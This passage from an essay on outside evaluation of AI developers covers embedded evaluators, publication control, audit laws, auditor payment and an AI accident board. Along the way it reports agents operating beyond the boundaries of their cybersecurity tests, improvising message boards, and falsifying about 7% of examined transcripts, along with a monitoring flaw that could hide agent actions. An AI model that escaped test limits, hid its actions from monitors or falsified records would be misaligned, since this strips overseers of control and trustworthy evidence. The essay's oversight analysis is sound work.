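| Freedom to publish | OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol | No approval of the report, but companies could withhold private information or leave silently | OpenAI could redact almost anything private |

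METR's financial position was fairly good in all three. The other four conditions depended mostly on how much the companies chose to allow.

### Embedded evaluators

An **embedded evaluator** is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues compare the idea with on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

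An embedded evaluator can watch how staff respond to an alert, follow up a chance remark and return a month later to see whether anyone fixed the fault. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They think evaluators should receive whatever they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The evaluators should take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. This would partly solve the problem of rejected warnings, because executives would no longer have the last word.

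OpenAI's first trial of such access, from 21 July to 11 August, was far more restricted. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who had to use OpenAI's computers. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The researchers had agreed not to reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers haven't verified this.

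By mid-October Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It had also agreed to give a six-person team from METR employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the same article, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasted them with the resident teams that examine large banks, which draw on decades of experience. Krell is right about a full audit, but six people could learn a lot about one part of the process, such as what happens to alerts.

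OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
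- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are worthwhile, but they give assessors less access than Altman promised. NPR reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that apparently only two of the four may talk to staff. An assessor looking for a warning that never reached the right manager would want to start with those messages and conversations.

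thezvi identifies a larger omission, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had also proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI accepted. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is plausible for a first phase, so the fairest test will be whether it widens the access once the pilots end in 2027.

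### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publication. One of the sources thought Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

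Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. Researchers from METR and Redwood had accepted a stricter rule for the summer pilot.

The companies have good reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to another. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. But employees may be less willing to admit a mistake to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. The same fact can also be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, such as how OpenAI trained the model behind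 the breach. OpenAI removed details of that training from the August report.

Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and would have the evaluator say whether the redactions affect her conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is a clear advance on the summer pilot because readers learn when to be less confident, even though the withheld information stays secret.

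A developer can also delay bad news. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. Security researchers routinely allow this, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay needs a fixed deadline, or a company could postpone a report by postponing the repair. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disclosure periods and resolving disputes. Their value will depend on what happens when OpenAI and an assessor disagree about a damaging finding.

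### Outsiders make the same mistakes

Outside testers can also wrongly assume that a test is sealed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found its models operating beyond the intended boundaries of their cybersecurity tests. OpenAI attributed this to the testers' set-up and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. The testers deserve credit for identifying the incidents, but, like OpenAI, they had underestimated the models.

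The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that is financially independent of the developers, had similar trouble in its tests of Mythos 5. Its independence doesn't make its test environment any safer. METR also notes that other companies' agents have improvised their own message boards, and refers to the institute's incident report on its cyber tests.

Hiring a contractor can create new opportunities for structural secrecy, as Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular showed. The developer may not be able to see the contractor's network, and the contractor may not know what the new model can do. If a contractor works for several developers, one wrong setting can also expose all of them to the same failure.

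An outside evaluation therefore needs its own safety process. The contract should state who checks the network, who watches the run and who can stop it, and both sides should have to confirm the answers before the model starts.

### What the law requires

Most outside evaluation is still voluntary. OpenAI links its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro notes, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

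Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its law SB 315, from July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check compliance with the law, including its requirement that developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The audit would expose a company whose practice differs from its policy. But each company writes its own framework, so it could pass the audit by following weak rules.

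California passed SB 813 in September 2026. Under this law, the state will officially recognise "independent verification organisations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could make good evaluators easier to identify, but they don't give evaluators the right to enter a company. Kalkar and colleagues also list a Connecticut pilot scheme, which can select up to five such organisations to assess AI systems against the state's standards.

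Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. This commitment focuses on the model, so a company could meet it with tests that reveal little about its internal safety process.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A federal law could also displace state rules. If Congress displaced them before 2028 without requiring audits, the Illinois audit requirement would end before any auditor had started work.

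What the assessor examines matters more than how often the law requires an assessment. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested. If a developer releases a model every few months, an annual assessment of one model will soon be out of date. An assessment of how the company handles alerts would stay relevant for longer, because the same people may deal with alerts about the next model.

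### When companies pay their auditors

An auditor has a reason to avoid offending a client that can replace her, even if nobody asks her to change her report. Illinois requires an independent audit, but the developer hires the auditor. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however good Faculty's staff are.

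Assessors can have financial ties to their clients beyond payment. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor has a large interest in pleasing a client that might one day buy it.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors can report much more honestly when their clients don't pay them. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their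 pollution.

Governments could adapt this by charging frontier developers a levy and using it to pay evaluators whom the developers don't choose. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the payer from the evaluator. But smoke is much easier to measure again than a model's intentions, and there are few qualified AI evaluators to assign. A central fund would make evaluators less afraid to report what they found, but it wouldn't improve their tests.

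### Investigating accidents without an invitation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States and doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to do so. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. It can subpoena records and decides for itself how far back to look. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board's own staff do the analysis. The NTSB publishes recommendations but can't punish anyone or change a rule. The Department of Transportation has to respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

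A similar board for AI could have traced the Hugging Face breach back to May and questioned OpenAI's staff about how they handled the early warnings, which was outside the scope that METR and Redwood had agreed with the company.

American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the agency to write plainly about what went wrong. OpenAI was facing subpoenas when it published its own account, so it had good reason to be careful about what it admitted.

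An AI board would need some different powers. Air crash investigators can examine wreckage, but nearly all the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's computers, and the AI agents may interfere with it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests. Developers would need a legal duty to keep records that their models can't alter, much as airliners have to carry flight recorders. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period, so an AI board would also have to work faster.

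Embedded evaluators who already knew the company could help with that speed. They could also look for faults before anything went wrong, whereas an accident board can act only after an accident, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.
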